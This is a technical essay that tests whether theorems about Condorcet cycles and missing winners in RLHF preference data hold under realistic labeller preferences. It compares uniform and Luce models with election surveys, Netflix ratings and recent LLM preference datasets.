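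No potential winner can be the favourite of a large share of labellers when there are many responses and their weights are not too unequal. The chance that a labeller ranks a given response first is that response's share of the total weight, so if the largest weight is ten times the smallest, no response among 1,000 can be the first choice of more than about 1 percent of people. As the number of responses grows, each one's share shrinks towards zero, much as it does under IC, and it becomes harder for any response to rank near the top for several labellers at once.

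Liu and colleagues also allow some labellers to ignore the model. In Corollary 3.8, k of the m labellers can have any rankings, even coordinated ones, provided that they are independent of the other labellers and that k is less than $m - \lceil m/2 \rceil$. This limit allows one arbitrary labeller out of four or five, two out of seven, and 49 out of 101. The chance of a winning response still falls to zero.

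With three labellers, the corollary requires all of them to follow the Luce model. Liu and colleagues describe the condition in prose as more than half of the labellers following the model, which two out of three would satisfy, but the corollary doesn't cover that case. The gap doesn't matter under IC, because the responses are interchangeable and so fixing one labeller's ranking in advance does not change the probability of a winner.

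The guaranteed rate can also become very slow. When 49 of 101 labellers are arbitrary, the upper bound shrinks only as $n^{-1/51}$, ignoring logarithmic factors, so halving $n^{-1/51}$ requires about two quadrillion ($2^{51}$) times as many responses.

### Few labellers or few responses

The two sides take different limits. Both List and Tsetlin et al. fix the number of responses at three and let the number of voters grow, so sampling error disappears. Liu et al. fix the number of labellers and add responses, so sampling error remains and can affect more and more pairs of responses.

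Both limits can apply to the same kind of population. Suppose the largest weight is ten times the smallest and a developer asks 101 labellers. With three responses, weighted 1, $\sqrt{10}$ and 10, the population splits 76 to 24 on the closest pairs, and the chance of a cycle is less than one in a million. With 100 responses, their weights spaced by a constant factor over the same range, the population splits only 50.6 to 49.4 on neighbouring responses, and a majority of the labellers prefers the higher-weighted one about 55 percent of the time. Each group of three neighbours then forms a cycle almost as often as under IC. The 100 responses contain 33 separate groups of this kind, so the chance of at least one cycle is over 90 percent.

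More labellers would help, but about 70,000 people would need to compare two neighbouring responses for the sample majority to be right 99.9 percent of the time. Doubling the number of responses halves the gap between neighbours, which quadruples the number of people needed.

Far fewer labellers would be needed if the margins did not shrink. Tsetlin and colleagues mention that when every pair has a margin of at least ten percentage points, such as 55 to 45, a sample of 951 voters keeps the probability of a cycle below 0.1 percent times the number of pairs. That is 0.3 percent for three candidates and 3.6 percent for nine. A similar calculation for 1,000 candidates gives about 3,000 voters to keep the probability below 1 percent. But if the largest weight is ten times the smallest, at most 12 responses can have margins this large between every pair.

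Bounded weights thus force near-ties, and near-ties produce cycles when there are few labellers. This is why the constants in the bound on cycles depend on the number of labellers in Theorem 2.3, though they do not under IC. No better proof could remove this dependence entirely, because for any fixed set of unequal weights, the probability of a cycle falls to zero as labellers are added.

In the discussion at the end of the revised text, Liu and colleagues leave open what happens when labellers and responses both increase. For evenly spaced weights like those in the example, a rough calculation suggests that cycles are nearly certain if the number of labellers is small compared with $n^2$, where $n$ is the number of responses, and nearly absent if it is large compared with $n^2 \log n$. A developer who has a fixed labelling budget but can generate unlimited responses from an LLM will be in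 the first situation.

Even then, most of the cycles involve responses that the population likes almost equally, so a reward model that orders them wrongly does little harm. In the example with 100 responses, the rewards $\log \lambda_i$ still predict every population preference exactly, however many cycles the 101 labellers produce.

### What bounded weights leave out

Requiring the weights to stay within a fixed range is a mild restriction for a fixed set of responses, since any finite set of positive weights has a largest and a smallest member. It is a strong restriction when the number of responses goes to infinity, because the range can't widen as the set grows.

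It excludes, among other things, a standout response. Let $s$ be the most popular response's share of the total weight, which is also the probability that a labeller ranks it first. If two of three labellers rank it first, it beats every other response, so the probability of a winning response is at least $3s^2 - 2s^3$. This lower bound is 50 percent when the share is one half and about 90 percent when it is 80 percent, no matter how many other responses there are. The probability of a winner can therefore approach zero only if the top response's share does too. A factual question with one correct answer and endless wrong ones could easily have a standout response.

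Poor responses cause a similar problem for the winner theorems. Suppose nine responses are equally popular and the model can also write 991 others that nobody would choose over any of the nine. With three labellers, a winner exists 70 percent of the time, the same as with the nine alone, whereas 1,000 equally popular responses would give a winner only about 9 percent of the time. The chance of a winner depends on the number of serious contenders, and an LLM's ability to generate unlimited text does not by itself make that number large.

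Liu and colleagues note that Theorem 3.2 can also be applied when the weights depend on $n$, with a different rate. But with three labellers, the upper bound approaches zero only if the ratio $B/A$ stays below roughly one sixteenth of $\log n$. If the rewards $\log \lambda_i$ came from a normal distribution, the gap between the highest and lowest rewards would widen as $n$ grew, and the ratio would eventually exceed this limit, however narrow the distribution. The chance of a winner might still fall to zero, because no single response would keep a fixed share of the weight, but the theorem would not prove it.

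The Luce model relaxes IC's requirement that all responses be equally appealing, but like IC, it also leaves out similarity between responses. If a population splits evenly on every pair, the pairwise formula forces all the weights to be equal, and the model reduces to IC. It therefore cannot describe two equal camps with opposite rankings, or the earlier example of two rhyming and two unrhymed poems. In both cases the population splits evenly on every pair, yet an odd number of labellers never produces a cycle.

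Tastes like these are common where background shapes preferences, the situation the first preprint used to justify IC. A mixture of Luce models with different weights for each group could represent them, but the theorems give every labeller the same weights, apart from the arbitrary minority in Corollary 3.8. Liu and colleagues ask whether the behaviour they found is universal across other distributions of preferences. It cannot be, because when labellers fall into the two camps, any odd-sized sample has a larger camp, and that camp's favourite always wins.

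### The size of the constants

A theorem about a limit can be true but uninformative at the sizes developers use. For Theorem 2.3, the table compares the published bound with the exact formula for three labellers. The third column shows how many responses are enough to guarantee that a cycle is more likely than not according to the exact formula, and the last column shows how many are enough according to the bound.

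| Largest weight divided by smallest | Least chance of a cycle among three responses | Enough responses, exact formula | Enough responses, Theorem 2.3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (IC) | 5.6% | 39 | about 450 |
| 2 | 4.2% | 51 | about 29,000 |
| 10 | 0.29% | 726 | about 450 million |

With three labellers, cycles are therefore nearly as common as under IC if no response is preferred to another by more than two to one. The published bound is much weaker because it counts only one of the ways three labellers can form a cycle and uses the lowest possible probability for each of their rankings. The bound weakens further as labellers are added, since the probability for each group of responses contains m factors of at most one sixth.

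The upper bound on the chance of a winning response is looser still. It is the sum of three terms. For three labellers, equal weights and n = 1,000, the first is

$$4 \times 1{,}001 \times 1{,}000^{-3/2} \times (\log 1{,}000)^3 \times (\log 1{,}000 + 1)^3 \times 2^6,$$

or about 1.3 million. This is the term that determines the rate for very large n. The third term, which eventually becomes negligible, is about $10^{36}$ at this size. Since no probability exceeds one, the bound says nothing until there are more than $10^{30}$ responses. The first preprint's bound, which covered only IC, needed more than $10^{21}$.

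Theorem 3.3 gives a lower bound of about 0.01 percent for the same case, so the two theorems together place the chance of a winner among about 1,000 responses between 0.01 and 100 percent. Sauermann's formula for IC gives about 9 percent. Unequal weights widen the gap between the bounds. If the largest weight is twice the smallest, the first term of the upper bound is 64 times as large and the lower bound is one eighth as large.

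The revised text's evidence for realistic numbers of unequal responses consists of its simulations. Liu and colleagues gave one response a larger weight, gave the rest equal weights, and estimated how often the favoured response won. They tried seven sizes of advantage, with three to six labellers and between 100 and 400 responses, and report that the results match the theoretical rate.

The simulations gave the favoured response only a modest advantage. Its weight was at most 1.65 times that of each rival, so people preferred it to any given rival at most 62 percent of the time. Even with that weight, it would be the first choice of only about one person in 180 among 300 responses. The simulations did not include a response that a large share of people would rank first, or unequal weights among the rivals.

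## How real preferences compare with the uniform model

Theorems and simulations show what follows if people's rankings are close to uniform, but testing that assumption requires data on real preferences. Political scientists have the most data, because election surveys ask large samples of voters about the same few parties. Data on preferences between LLM responses are newer and more limited.

### Elections and films

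Barbaro and Kurella (2025), in *On the prevalence of Condorcet’s paradox*, note that a 2014 literature review left the paradox's practical relevance unsettled, largely for lack of reliable data. To fill this gap, they used surveys from 212 parliamentary and 41 presidential elections in 59 countries. An average of about 1,730 people per survey rated up to nine parties or candidates on an 11-point scale. Barbaro and Kurella turned each person's ratings into a ranking, counting equal ratings as ties.

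A cycle prevented any candidate from beating all the others in only one of the 253 elections, the 2011 presidential election in Peru. Weighting the respondents to correct for under-represented groups of voters removed even that cycle. A search for cycles below the winner, which covered every set of three parties or candidates, found five cycles in 8,099 sets. Large electorates that satisfied impartial culture (IC) would have produced about 710, or about 430 if rankings with ties were as likely as rankings without them.

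Barbaro and Kurella also tested uniformity directly. If every ranking is equally likely, a party is equally likely to occupy each position, so in a five-party contest, a fifth of respondents should rank any given party first and a fifth should rank it last. They rejected this prediction at the 5 percent significance level for 1,422 of 1,429 parties and candidates. If IC were true, they would have rejected it for about 71. With so many respondents, though, the test detects departures too small to affect any majority, so the cycle counts are a better guide to how far real electorates are from IC.

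They attribute the lack of cycles mainly to ideology. People rate a party lower the further it is from them on a left–right scale, and they seldom rank a centrist party last. In the Dutch election of 2017, 342 respondents preferred the centre-left party D66 to the conservative VVD, and 327 preferred the VVD. Between the VVD and the green party GroenLinks, the split was 376 to 368. These pairs alone could have fit IC, but only about 5 percent of respondents ranked GroenLinks first, the VVD second and D66 last, compared with 17 percent under IC. The most direct route to a cycle would have needed many more people with that ranking.

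Films are a useful second case because taste in films depends less on a single left–right scale. Mattei, Forshee and Goldsmith, in *An Empirical Study of Voting Rules and Manipulation with Large Datasets*, used about 100 million ratings that Netflix had released for a prize competition. For each set of three or four films, they found the users who had given every film in the set a different rating, and treated them as an electorate if there were at least 350 of them. This produced 14 million elections with three films and 11 million with four.

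Hardly any of these elections were strictly single-peaked, a condition that would have ruled out cycles. Still, each type of cycle they counted appeared in at most 0.4 percent of the four-film elections in each of their ten samples of films, compared with about 26 percent for large electorates under IC.

Mattei and colleagues also measured how far each electorate was from IC. If $p_i$ is the share of users who hold the i-th of k possible rankings, the Euclidean distance $d$ from equal shares satisfies

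$$d^2 = \sum_i p_i^2 - \frac{1}{k}.$$

The sum is the probability that two randomly drawn users hold the same ranking. For three films, the average distances in the ten samples run from 0.29 to 0.34, so two users share a ranking roughly 25 to 28 percent of the time, compared with 17 percent under IC. For four films, two users share a ranking roughly 9 to 13 percent of the time, compared with 4 percent under IC.

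Their explanation is that most people rate good films above bad ones. For example, *The Godfather* will beat *Mega Shark vs. Crocosaurus* in nearly any electorate, whatever the voters' backgrounds.

The way Mattei and colleagues selected the elections also biases the comparison against IC, as they acknowledge. Netflix users rated films from one to five stars, so a user can strictly rank four films only by giving each a different rating. Anyone who considered two of the films about equally good is excluded. Sets of similar films, where preferences might be closest to uniform, are therefore less likely to reach the threshold of 350 users. This bias probably explains part of the gap between 0.4 and 26 percent, though it would have to be very strong to explain all of it.

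### From parties to responses

These results transfer only partly to LLM responses, in part because fewer people judge them. Sampling error matters little in a survey of 1,730 people except in close contests, but three labellers can easily produce a cycle that the population does not have. Mattei and colleagues cite Gehrlein's conclusion that Condorcet's paradox is likely only in very small electorates, which would include a group of labellers.

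The number of options also differs. If three responses formed a cycle as rarely as three parties do (five in 8,099), a set of 300 responses, which contains almost 4.5 million triples, would still have about 2,750 three-way cycles on average. The election data are therefore only weak evidence that a large set of responses has no cycle, even though they are strong evidence that a typical triple is not cyclic.

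Voters have also heard about the parties for years, and the parties try to be distinguishable. A labeller, by contrast, reads a handful of texts for the first time, often with no strong feelings about them, and the texts may differ very little.

Jiang, Chai and colleagues (2025), in *Artificial Hivemind*, measured how little language models' responses to the same prompt vary. They took 100 open-ended prompts from real conversations with chatbots, sampled 50 responses to each from every model they tested, and compared the responses using embeddings, which represent a text's meaning as a list of numbers. In 79 percent of cases, the average similarity between a model's responses to the same prompt was above 0.8. Responses drawn at random from all the prompts scored between 0.1 and 0.2. Different models also gave similar responses. When 25 models each wrote 50 metaphors about time, the 1,250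 answers formed two visible clusters, a large one around "time is a river" and a smaller one around "time is a weaver".

People might split almost evenly between two versions of the river metaphor, as the impartial culture assumption requires, but those who dislike the metaphor will probably rank most versions of it low. Many pairs among the 1,250 metaphors could therefore be nearly tied even if the distribution of rankings is far from uniform.

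### How to read an agreement rate

Researchers who collect preferences between LLM responses often report how frequently two labellers prefer the same response in a pair. This is the same kind of measure as the chance that two Netflix users share a ranking, applied to two options. If a share $p$ of the population prefers one of the responses, two randomly drawn labellers agree with probability

$$A = p^2 + (1-p)^2.$$

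Under IC, agreement is 50 percent on every pair. If all pairs are equally lopsided, we can also work backwards from agreement to the larger of the two shares:

$$p = \frac{1 + \sqrt{2A - 1}}{2}.$$

| Agreement | Split, if every pair has the same one | Largest possible share of evenly split pairs |
|---|---|---|
| 50% (IC) | 50–50 | 100% |
| 63% | 75–25 | 74% |
| 72.6% | 84–16 | 55% |
| 78.1% | 87–13 | 44% |

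The third row is the agreement rate that Ouyang and colleagues reported for OpenAI's labellers in 2022. It is of historical interest because developers have long since replaced the models those labellers judged. Still, a typical split of 84 to 16 is far from the even split expected under the uniform model.

The splits will not be the same for every pair, and this limits what an average can show. In general,

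$$A = \frac{1}{2} + 2 \times \text{the average of } \left(p - \tfrac{1}{2}\right)^2 \text{ over all pairs}.$$

Agreement therefore measures the average squared distance from an even split, and a few very lopsided pairs can account for most of it. An agreement rate of 72.6 percent could mean that labellers are unanimous on 45 percent of the pairs and evenly split on the other 55 percent. The last column of the table gives the largest possible share of evenly split pairs, $2(1-A)$. An overall rate well above 50 percent shows that IC fails for the dataset as a whole, but IC could still hold for subjective prompts if they are among the evenly split ones. Researchers need agreement rates for each kind of prompt to test this.

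Mistakes by labellers push agreement towards 50 percent. If each labeller independently gives the opposite of their real preference with probability $e$, the excess over 50 percent shrinks by a factor of $(1-2e)^2$. With an error rate of 10 percent, this factor is 0.64, so an observed agreement of 72.6 percent would correspond to a true agreement of about 85 percent. An agreement rate close to 50 percent might therefore reflect diverse tastes, or only tired labellers or a confusing task.

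Careless answers would also distort a count of cycles. If labellers judged each pair separately and chose at random, their answers would follow the coin-toss model, in which three responses form a cycle 25 percent of the time. A dataset full of errors could therefore contain more cycles than IC predicts. Developers can remove labellers who seem careless, but this can also remove people with unusual tastes, which raises agreement artificially.

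Nor does agreement determine how common cycles are. Consider two populations that rank three responses:

- In the first, rankings follow a Luce model with weights 9, 3 and 1. The three pairs split 75–25, 75–25 and 90–10.
- In the second, 70 percent of people rank the responses $y_1 \succ y_2 \succ y_3$, 15 percent $y_2 \succ y_3 \succ y_1$ and 15 percent $y_3 \succ y_1 \succ y_2$. The pairs split 85–15, 85–15 and 70–30.

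Average agreement is 69 percent in both populations. But three labellers from the Luce population form a cycle 0.8 percent of the time, compared with 9.5 percent for the other population, which is more often than under IC. Each population as a whole has a clear favourite and no majority cycle. So high agreement is evidence against uniform rankings, but it doesn't by itself show that small groups of labellers rarely produce cycles.

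### Datasets with several labellers per prompt

Some of the best-known preference datasets cannot show whether people disagree about the same prompt, because only one person judged each prompt. *Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture* (Zhang, Milli and colleagues, 2025) lists two examples: Anthropic's dataset on helpful and harmless responses, with about 169,000 comparisons, and PRISM, in which 1,500 people from many backgrounds talked to chatbots, often about values. PRISM records who made each choice, so it can show that preferences differ between people, but its participants wrote their own prompts and did not judge one another's. Newer datasets have more overlap in the prompts that different people judge.

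*PrivacyAlign* (2026) contains 1,350 pairs of responses by AI agents in situations involving private information, with 3,516 human annotations, about 2.6 per pair. Labellers said whether each response leaked something it shouldn't have, whether it left out something it should have included, and which of the two they preferred. Their preferences agreed 78.1 percent of the time, which is the rate we would expect if labellers split about 87 to 13 on every pair.

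That conversion is only approximate, as another of the dataset's statistics suggests. Cohen's kappa rescales agreement so that 0 is the level expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement:

$$\kappa = \frac{A - C}{1 - C},$$

where $C$ is the agreement expected by chance. For preferences, *PrivacyAlign* gives a kappa of 0.606, which implies that $C$ is about 44 percent. With only two possible answers and labellers who use them at similar rates, $C$ could not fall below 50 percent, so the labellers probably had a third option, such as calling the pair a tie.

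Labellers agreed on 75.8 percent of judgements about omissions, nearly as often as on preferences, but kappa was only 0.12 because chance could explain most of that agreement. They marked omissions in just 16.5 percent of responses, so two people answering at random at that rate would agree about 72 percent of the time. Agreement on preferences is easier to interpret because neither the first nor the second response is the usual answer if their order is random.

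People's values differ on what private information an assistant may pass on, but most people will recognise that revealing a secret is a fault in a response, which is probably one reason for the high agreement. The result is evidence against impartial culture for prompts like these, but much weaker evidence about preferences over poems or baby names.

*Artificial Hivemind* studies prompts closer to those for which the first preprint defended IC. It releases Infinity-Chat, a dataset of 26,070 open-ended queries with no single right answer. For 50 of these queries, 25 people judged each of ten pairs of responses. The paper measures their disagreement with entropy, which is highest when the answers are spread evenly and zero when everyone gives the same one. Entropy was high on average, so people often disagreed substantially about which response was better. This is the most favourable evidence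 for IC among these datasets.

But entropy also varied widely from pair to pair, and under IC it should vary very little. If labellers must choose one response or the other, the number who choose the first follows a binomial distribution with 25 trials and a probability of one half. The split is then no more lopsided than 17 to 8 for about 96 percent of pairs. Only about one pair in 250 would have 20 or more labellers on the same side, or about two of the 500 pairs in the dataset. A wide range of splits, with some pairs close to consensus, means that IC fails for much of even this open-ended material. It could still be roughly right for the prompts where all ten pairs divide evenly.

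Jiang and colleagues also found that reward models match human ratings less well when people disagree about responses of similar quality. This supports the worry that a single score represents disagreement poorly. But a reward model can misjudge an evenly split pair even when the population's preferences form a consistent order, so the finding is not evidence of cycles.

Researchers could look for cycles in data of this kind if the judged pairs share responses, since a cycle can't appear in ten pairs with no response in common. Infinity-Chat also includes ratings of individual responses. If the same people rated several responses to a prompt, researchers could convert the ratings into rankings, as Barbaro and Kurella did with ratings of political parties.

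### A survey of 15,000 people

In the largest of these studies, by Zhang and colleagues, the polling company YouGov surveyed a nationally representative sample of 3,000 people in each of the United States, France, Italy, Brazil and India. The prompts were everyday requests, such as a headline for a blog post or advice on public speaking. Each of the 60 prompts had four responses. Two were at opposite ends of a dimension of values, such as traditional and secular, one was balanced between them, and the fourth was a model's default answer. Each participant saw 20 of the prompts and picked a favourite response to each.

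Participants' choices varied widely within every country. Zhang and colleagues scored each choice 0, 0.5 or 1 by its position along the dimension and averaged each person's scores. The averages had a single peak near "balanced", with a substantial proportion of people on each side in both of the main dimensions they studied.

These averages are consistent with IC, but also with several alternatives. If everyone had picked at random among the three value-laden responses, the averages would also have peaked near the middle, with people scattered on all sides. A public made up of moderates, traditionalists and secularists could produce much the same averages. The two explanations differ in whether people who choose traditional answers to some prompts also tend to choose them for others. IC allows such consistency, but if it comes from people's values, someone who picks the traditional answer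 will probably prefer the balanced one to the secular one, and rankings of the three will tend to be single-peaked.

The survey could not show this directly, because participants named only their first choice, but it could precisely test IC's weaker prediction that each of the four responses is the favourite of 25 percent of people. With about 1,000 answers per prompt in each country, the standard error is about 1.4 percentage points, so a 35 percent share for any response would refute IC for that prompt and country.

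Zhang and colleagues report that the two main value dimensions did not account for significant variation between the five countries on these everyday prompts, although they found plenty within each country. For these prompts, nationality seems to be a poor guide to which values a person will want in an answer. This makes it less likely that people form national camps, but it also weakens the argument that varied backgrounds produce uniform rankings, because it casts doubt on the claim that cultural background makes rankings vary.

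The study also shows how much disagreement depends on the responses labellers see. When models generated four responses independently, only 15 percent of the sets contained a response that expressed traditional values, and 30 percent contained one that emphasised economic and physical security. Asking a model to write four responses representing diverse values raised these figures to 60 and 53 percent. In an independently generated set, a religious labeller and a secular one may have to choose between four secular answers, and they might agree on which is best written. They could disagree completely about a more varied set. An agreement rate therefore depends on both the group of labellers and the way the responses were generated.

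Zhang and colleagues used the more varied method to build a second dataset, Community Alignment. It has more than 233,000 comparisons by 3,603 people from the same five countries, and at least ten people judged each of 2,582 prompts. They trained the labellers, tested their attention and audited their written explanations, which should have limited careless answers. As in the survey, each labeller picked the best of four responses.

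Ten first choices are weak evidence about a single prompt. Even under IC, six or more of the ten labellers would pick the same response for about 8 percent of prompts. The full set of 2,582 prompts is much more informative because it supplies at least 116,000 pairs of labellers who judged the same four responses. Under IC, a quarter of these pairs should have picked the same one. If we treat the prompts as independent, the standard error is about 0.13 percentage points, so even 26 percent would be a clear departure. Running the same check separately for personal advice, humour or factual questions would show where IC comes closest to being true.

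Passing the check would not establish IC, because first choices leave most of each ranking unknown. Four responses have 24 possible rankings. A common rule of thumb for testing whether categories are equally likely requires an expected count of at least five in each, which means 120 complete rankings of the same four responses. Nine responses would require about 1.8 million. Ten or even 25 labellers per prompt are far too few for this test, so researchers have to pool prompts or test particular consequences of IC.

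One practical option is to ask each labeller to rank three responses. There are only six possible rankings, so 30 labellers per prompt would satisfy the rule of thumb. Complete rankings would distinguish IC from two opposed camps, which pairwise agreement cannot do. They would also show how often the majorities form a cycle, which under IC would happen in about 8.5 percent of groups of 29 labellers.

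### Circular choices by one judge

Some alignment papers treat cycles as an established feature of human preferences. For example, Huang, Li and colleagues (2026) write in *Transitivity Meets Cyclicity* that real preferences often show cyclic patterns. Among the works they cite are Tversky's 1969 study of cycles in individuals' choices and Gehrlein's 2006 book on Condorcet's paradox, which concerns cycles in a group's majority preferences. Neither source counts majority cycles among people who judged LLM responses.

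Huang and colleagues also offer some indirect evidence of cycles. They add a component that can represent cycles to an ordinary Bradley–Terry reward model. With Gemma-2B-it, a small model, this improves the score on RewardBench 2, a test of reward models, by 1.23 percent. Cycles in the data could explain the improvement, but a more flexible model can also predict better for other reasons. Huang and colleagues single out the model's performance on the part of the test that involves ties, which are not cycles.

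Cycles in an LLM's own choices are better documented. In *Multiple latent orderings better predict language model preferences*, Chawla, Thompson and Young (2026) repeatedly asked seven models to choose between pairs of items, using several wordings and presenting each pair in both orders. In one task, the models decided whom a runaway car should hit. OpenAI's GPT-OSS 20B tended to sacrifice a male athlete rather than a male executive, and the executive rather than an old woman, but the old woman rather than the athlete.

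Their statistical test checks for a weaker inconsistency than a cycle. If a model's choices came from a single set of scores with independent noise, and it chose A over B 80 percent of the time and B over C 70 percent of the time, it would choose A over C at least 80 percent of the time. A rate of 60 percent would violate this condition even though A still beats C. They found significant violations in nearly all combinations of model and task, including when they held the wording and order fixed.

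These inconsistencies come from a single judge, so they do not show that people's majority preferences are cyclic, any more than one labeller's circular choices would. Developers often use LLMs to judge responses in place of people, and a cycle in such data may come from the judging model alone.

Chawla and colleagues also fitted their model to people's answers in the Moral Machine experiment, which poses dilemmas about the same runaway car. The model combines several weighted orderings of the characters, and fitting the human answers took the equivalent of about 2.6 equally weighted orderings. A population that satisfied IC would need only one, with every character scored the same, because each comparison would split evenly. The estimate depends on a statistical method that favours a small number of orderings, and the choices concern potential victims, not responses to a prompt. Even so,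 a handful of shared orderings fits the answers better than a uniform spread does, on contested moral questions where people of different backgrounds might be expected to disagree in every possible way.

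## Using an unrealistic assumption as a benchmark

Theorists also use impartial culture (IC) as a benchmark, so evidence that real preferences are not uniform does not by itself discredit it. Boehmer and colleagues examined 130 papers with experiments on ranked elections from three AI conferences between 2009 and 2023. Researchers commonly agree that IC does not generate realistic elections, yet 54.6 percent of the papers used it, nearly twice as many as used the next most popular model.

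IC appeals to theorists partly because it treats every response alike, which lets them calculate exact figures for small sets of responses. By contrast, Liu and colleagues' upper bound for unequal responses is informative only for extremely large sets.

IC also has no parameters to choose, so researchers who use it always sample from the same distribution. If they instead simulate a shared ranking with random noise, their results will differ when one adds more noise than another. Reijngoud and Endriss, in *Voter Response to Iterated Poll Information*, call IC the de facto standard of social choice theory and value it as a baseline for comparison with earlier findings. Boehmer and colleagues largely accept this use, but they urge researchers to try other models as well and find it worrying that 16.2 percent of the papers relied on IC alone.

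Aki Lehtinen and Jaakko Kuorikoski argue in *Unrealistic Assumptions in Rational Choice Theory* (2007) that an unrealistic assumption can serve a reasonable methodological purpose even when researchers know how to describe reality better. Whether IC serves such a purpose depends on the conclusion a theorist wants to draw from it.

### An inference that runs one way

William Gehrlein and Dominique Lepelley describe one legitimate use in *Voting Paradoxes and Group Coherence* (2011). If a paradox is improbable even under conditions that exaggerate it, they reason, it must be very unlikely in reality. Applied to cycles, the argument assumes that

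$$P_{\text{real}}(\text{cycle}) \le P_{\text{IC}}(\text{cycle}).$$

If the right-hand side, the figure under IC, is 1 percent, the real probability is at most 1 percent, which is reassuring. A figure of 99 percent is not a reason for alarm, because the real probability could still be almost anything.

A low cycle rate under IC is reassuring only if IC overstates how often cycles occur. The theorem that IC maximises cycles covers only very large groups. With three labellers, a population divided among the rotations of one ranking produces cycles far more often than IC does, so a developer can take reassurance from a low rate only if they can rule out such populations.

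Liu and colleagues argue that reward models fail because cycles are highly likely under IC, and that NLHF gives more varied output because a winner is highly likely to be missing. Applying either conclusion to real labellers would require a model that understates how often these events occur, but IC is reputed to overstate this.

For small sets of responses, the benchmark argument counts against the claim it is meant to support. With three labellers and four responses, a Condorcet winner exists 89 percent of the time under IC. If winners are even more common in reality, unregularised NLHF would nearly always give a single response.

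Other papers can also cite the result without stating the assumption. *Theoretical Tensions in RLHF* (Xiao, Shi and colleagues, 2025), by the same five researchers as Liu and colleagues' paper, cites that earlier work as showing that cycles are highly probable, even with three labellers. The citing sentence does not mention any assumption about how rankings are distributed.

### Possibility results and limits

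Liu and colleagues could reply that their theorems are not forecasts. In the revised text, they argue that asymptotic limits give insight into the fundamental constraints on alignment methods, even if developers never reach those limits.

If the theorems only show what is possible, however, IC adds little to them. The three-labeller paradox already proves, without a probability distribution, that there can be majority preferences no reward model can represent. IC shows that such cycles don't require carefully arranged rankings, since rankings drawn at random also produce them. This is a good answer to the objection that cycles are contrived, but it doesn't show how common they are among real labellers.

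The Luce extension is a better reply because a conclusion that holds for many different distributions is more likely to hold for the real one, even if none of them is exactly right. But every Luce model with bounded weights leaves out camps, similar responses and standout favourites. A fuller test would vary those features too.

### Other models of labellers

The Mallows model, in which labellers depart at random from a shared central ranking, makes the probability of a ranking proportional to $\phi^d$, where $d$ is the number of pairs on which the two rankings disagree. If $\phi = 0$, everyone holds the central ranking, and $\phi = 1$ gives IC. At $\phi = 0.5$, the population splits two to one on any two neighbours in the central ranking. A developer could estimate $\phi$ and the central ranking by asking a group of labellers to rank the same responses. For three labellers and three responses,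 the probability of a cycle is

$$\frac{6\phi^4}{(1+\phi)^2(1+\phi+\phi^2)^3}.$$

A mixture of Mallows models divides the population into groups, each with its own central ranking and level of noise. It can describe opposed camps, or a population with cyclic majorities if it has three groups centred on the rotations of one ranking. To fit a mixture, a developer needs several comparisons from each labeller, because one comparison reveals very little about which group the labeller belongs to.

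Urn models drop the assumption that labellers' rankings are independent. The urn starts with one copy of each of the $n!$ possible rankings of $n$ responses. Each labeller in turn draws a ranking at random and puts it back with $\alpha \cdot n!$ extra copies, so a larger $\alpha$ makes labellers repeat one another's rankings more often. Setting $\alpha = 0$ gives IC, and $\alpha = 1/n!$ gives impartial anonymous culture. The share of pairs of labellers with identical rankings, averaged over many prompts, would determine $\alpha$. If 10 percent of pairs gave the same ranking of nine responses, $\alpha$ would be about 0.11.

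With three labellers, the extra copies have no effect on the draws with probability

$$\frac{1}{(1+\alpha)(1+2\alpha)},$$

and the labellers then behave as they would under IC. Otherwise, at least two of them hold the same ranking, which decides every majority and prevents a cycle. The probability of a cycle is therefore the IC figure multiplied by this fraction, however many responses there are.

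In a spatial model, labellers and responses are points in a space whose dimensions represent issues or qualities, and each labeller ranks the responses from nearest to farthest. Similar responses lie close together, so labellers tend to rank them near each other. With two dimensions, at most 583 of the 362,880 rankings of nine responses can occur. With one dimension, an odd number of labellers can never produce a cycle, because the labeller in the middle agrees with the majority on every pair. To fit a spatial model, a developer would need to locate the responses, perhaps using embeddings or ratings of the values they express, and then collect enough comparisons from each labeller to locate that labeller too.

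Resampling means drawing small groups at random from people whose rankings are already on record, rather than generating rankings from a formula. Regenwetter and colleagues did this with election surveys. The samples reflect any camps and near-ties in the data, but they contain no information about responses that nobody ranked. The method also requires many complete rankings of the same responses, which neither Community Alignment nor Infinity-Chat directly provides.

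The table applies some of these models to three labellers.

| Model | Cycle among 3 responses | Cycle among 300 responses | No winner among 300 responses |
|---|---|---|---|
| IC | 5.6% | at least 99.7% | 85% |
| Mallows, $\phi = 0.5$ | 3.1% | at least 95% | at most 50% |
| Two equal Mallows groups with opposite central rankings, $\phi = 0.5$ | 5.2% | at least 98% | at most 69% |
| Urn, $\alpha = 0.5$ | 1.9% | 33% | 28% |
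| Spatial, one dimension | 0% | 0% | 0% |

The Mallows bounds on cycles use the same argument as Theorem 2.2. The order of any three adjacent responses in the central ranking follows a three-response Mallows model, independently of the order within any non-overlapping set of adjacent responses. The bounds on missing winners use first choices. At $\phi = 0.5$, at least half of the people in a group rank the group's top response first, and a response that two of the three labellers rank first must win.

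Liu and colleagues' claim about cycles therefore holds even in a population that largely agrees. With $\phi = 0.5$ and 300 responses, the average labeller disagrees with the central ranking on fewer than 1 percent of pairs, yet the majority preferences of three labellers almost always contain a cycle. But a reward model that followed the central ranking would match the population's majority on every pair, so the cycle is little evidence that reward models fail. The claim about missing winners does not hold, because a winner exists at least half the time, regardless of the number of responses.

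This comparison is a little unfair to Liu and colleagues, because it holds $\phi$ fixed as the number of responses grows. Boehmer and colleagues warn that elections of different sizes generated with the same $\phi$ are not comparable. At $\phi = 0.5$, labellers depart from the central ranking on about 30 percent of pairs when there are three responses, but on under 1 percent when there are 300. Boehmer and colleagues describe a normalised parameter that keeps this share constant. To keep it at 25 percent with 300 responses, $\phi$ must be about 0.98, and only about 2 percent of people then rank the top response first. The chance of a winner then probably shrinks as responses are added, much as it does under IC. The normalised version seems the better guide, because when an LLM keeps answering the same prompt, its new responses will mostly fall between its earlier ones.

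Both claims fail in the last two rows, but these populations are extreme in other ways. The urn model often gives two people exactly the same ranking of 300 responses, which is unlikely in practice, and few prompts produce responses that differ in only one respect. For realistic data, Boehmer and colleagues suggest Mallows models, urn models with a fairly low $\alpha$, and spatial models with at least two dimensions. Even with $\alpha = 0.1$, the probability of a cycle among three labellers would be below 76 percent.

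### Theory without a distribution of rankings

Some recent work on alignment avoids choosing between these models. Most methods that Halpern and colleagues survey take only the population's preference between each pair of responses as input, so theorists can study them without assuming how complete rankings are distributed.

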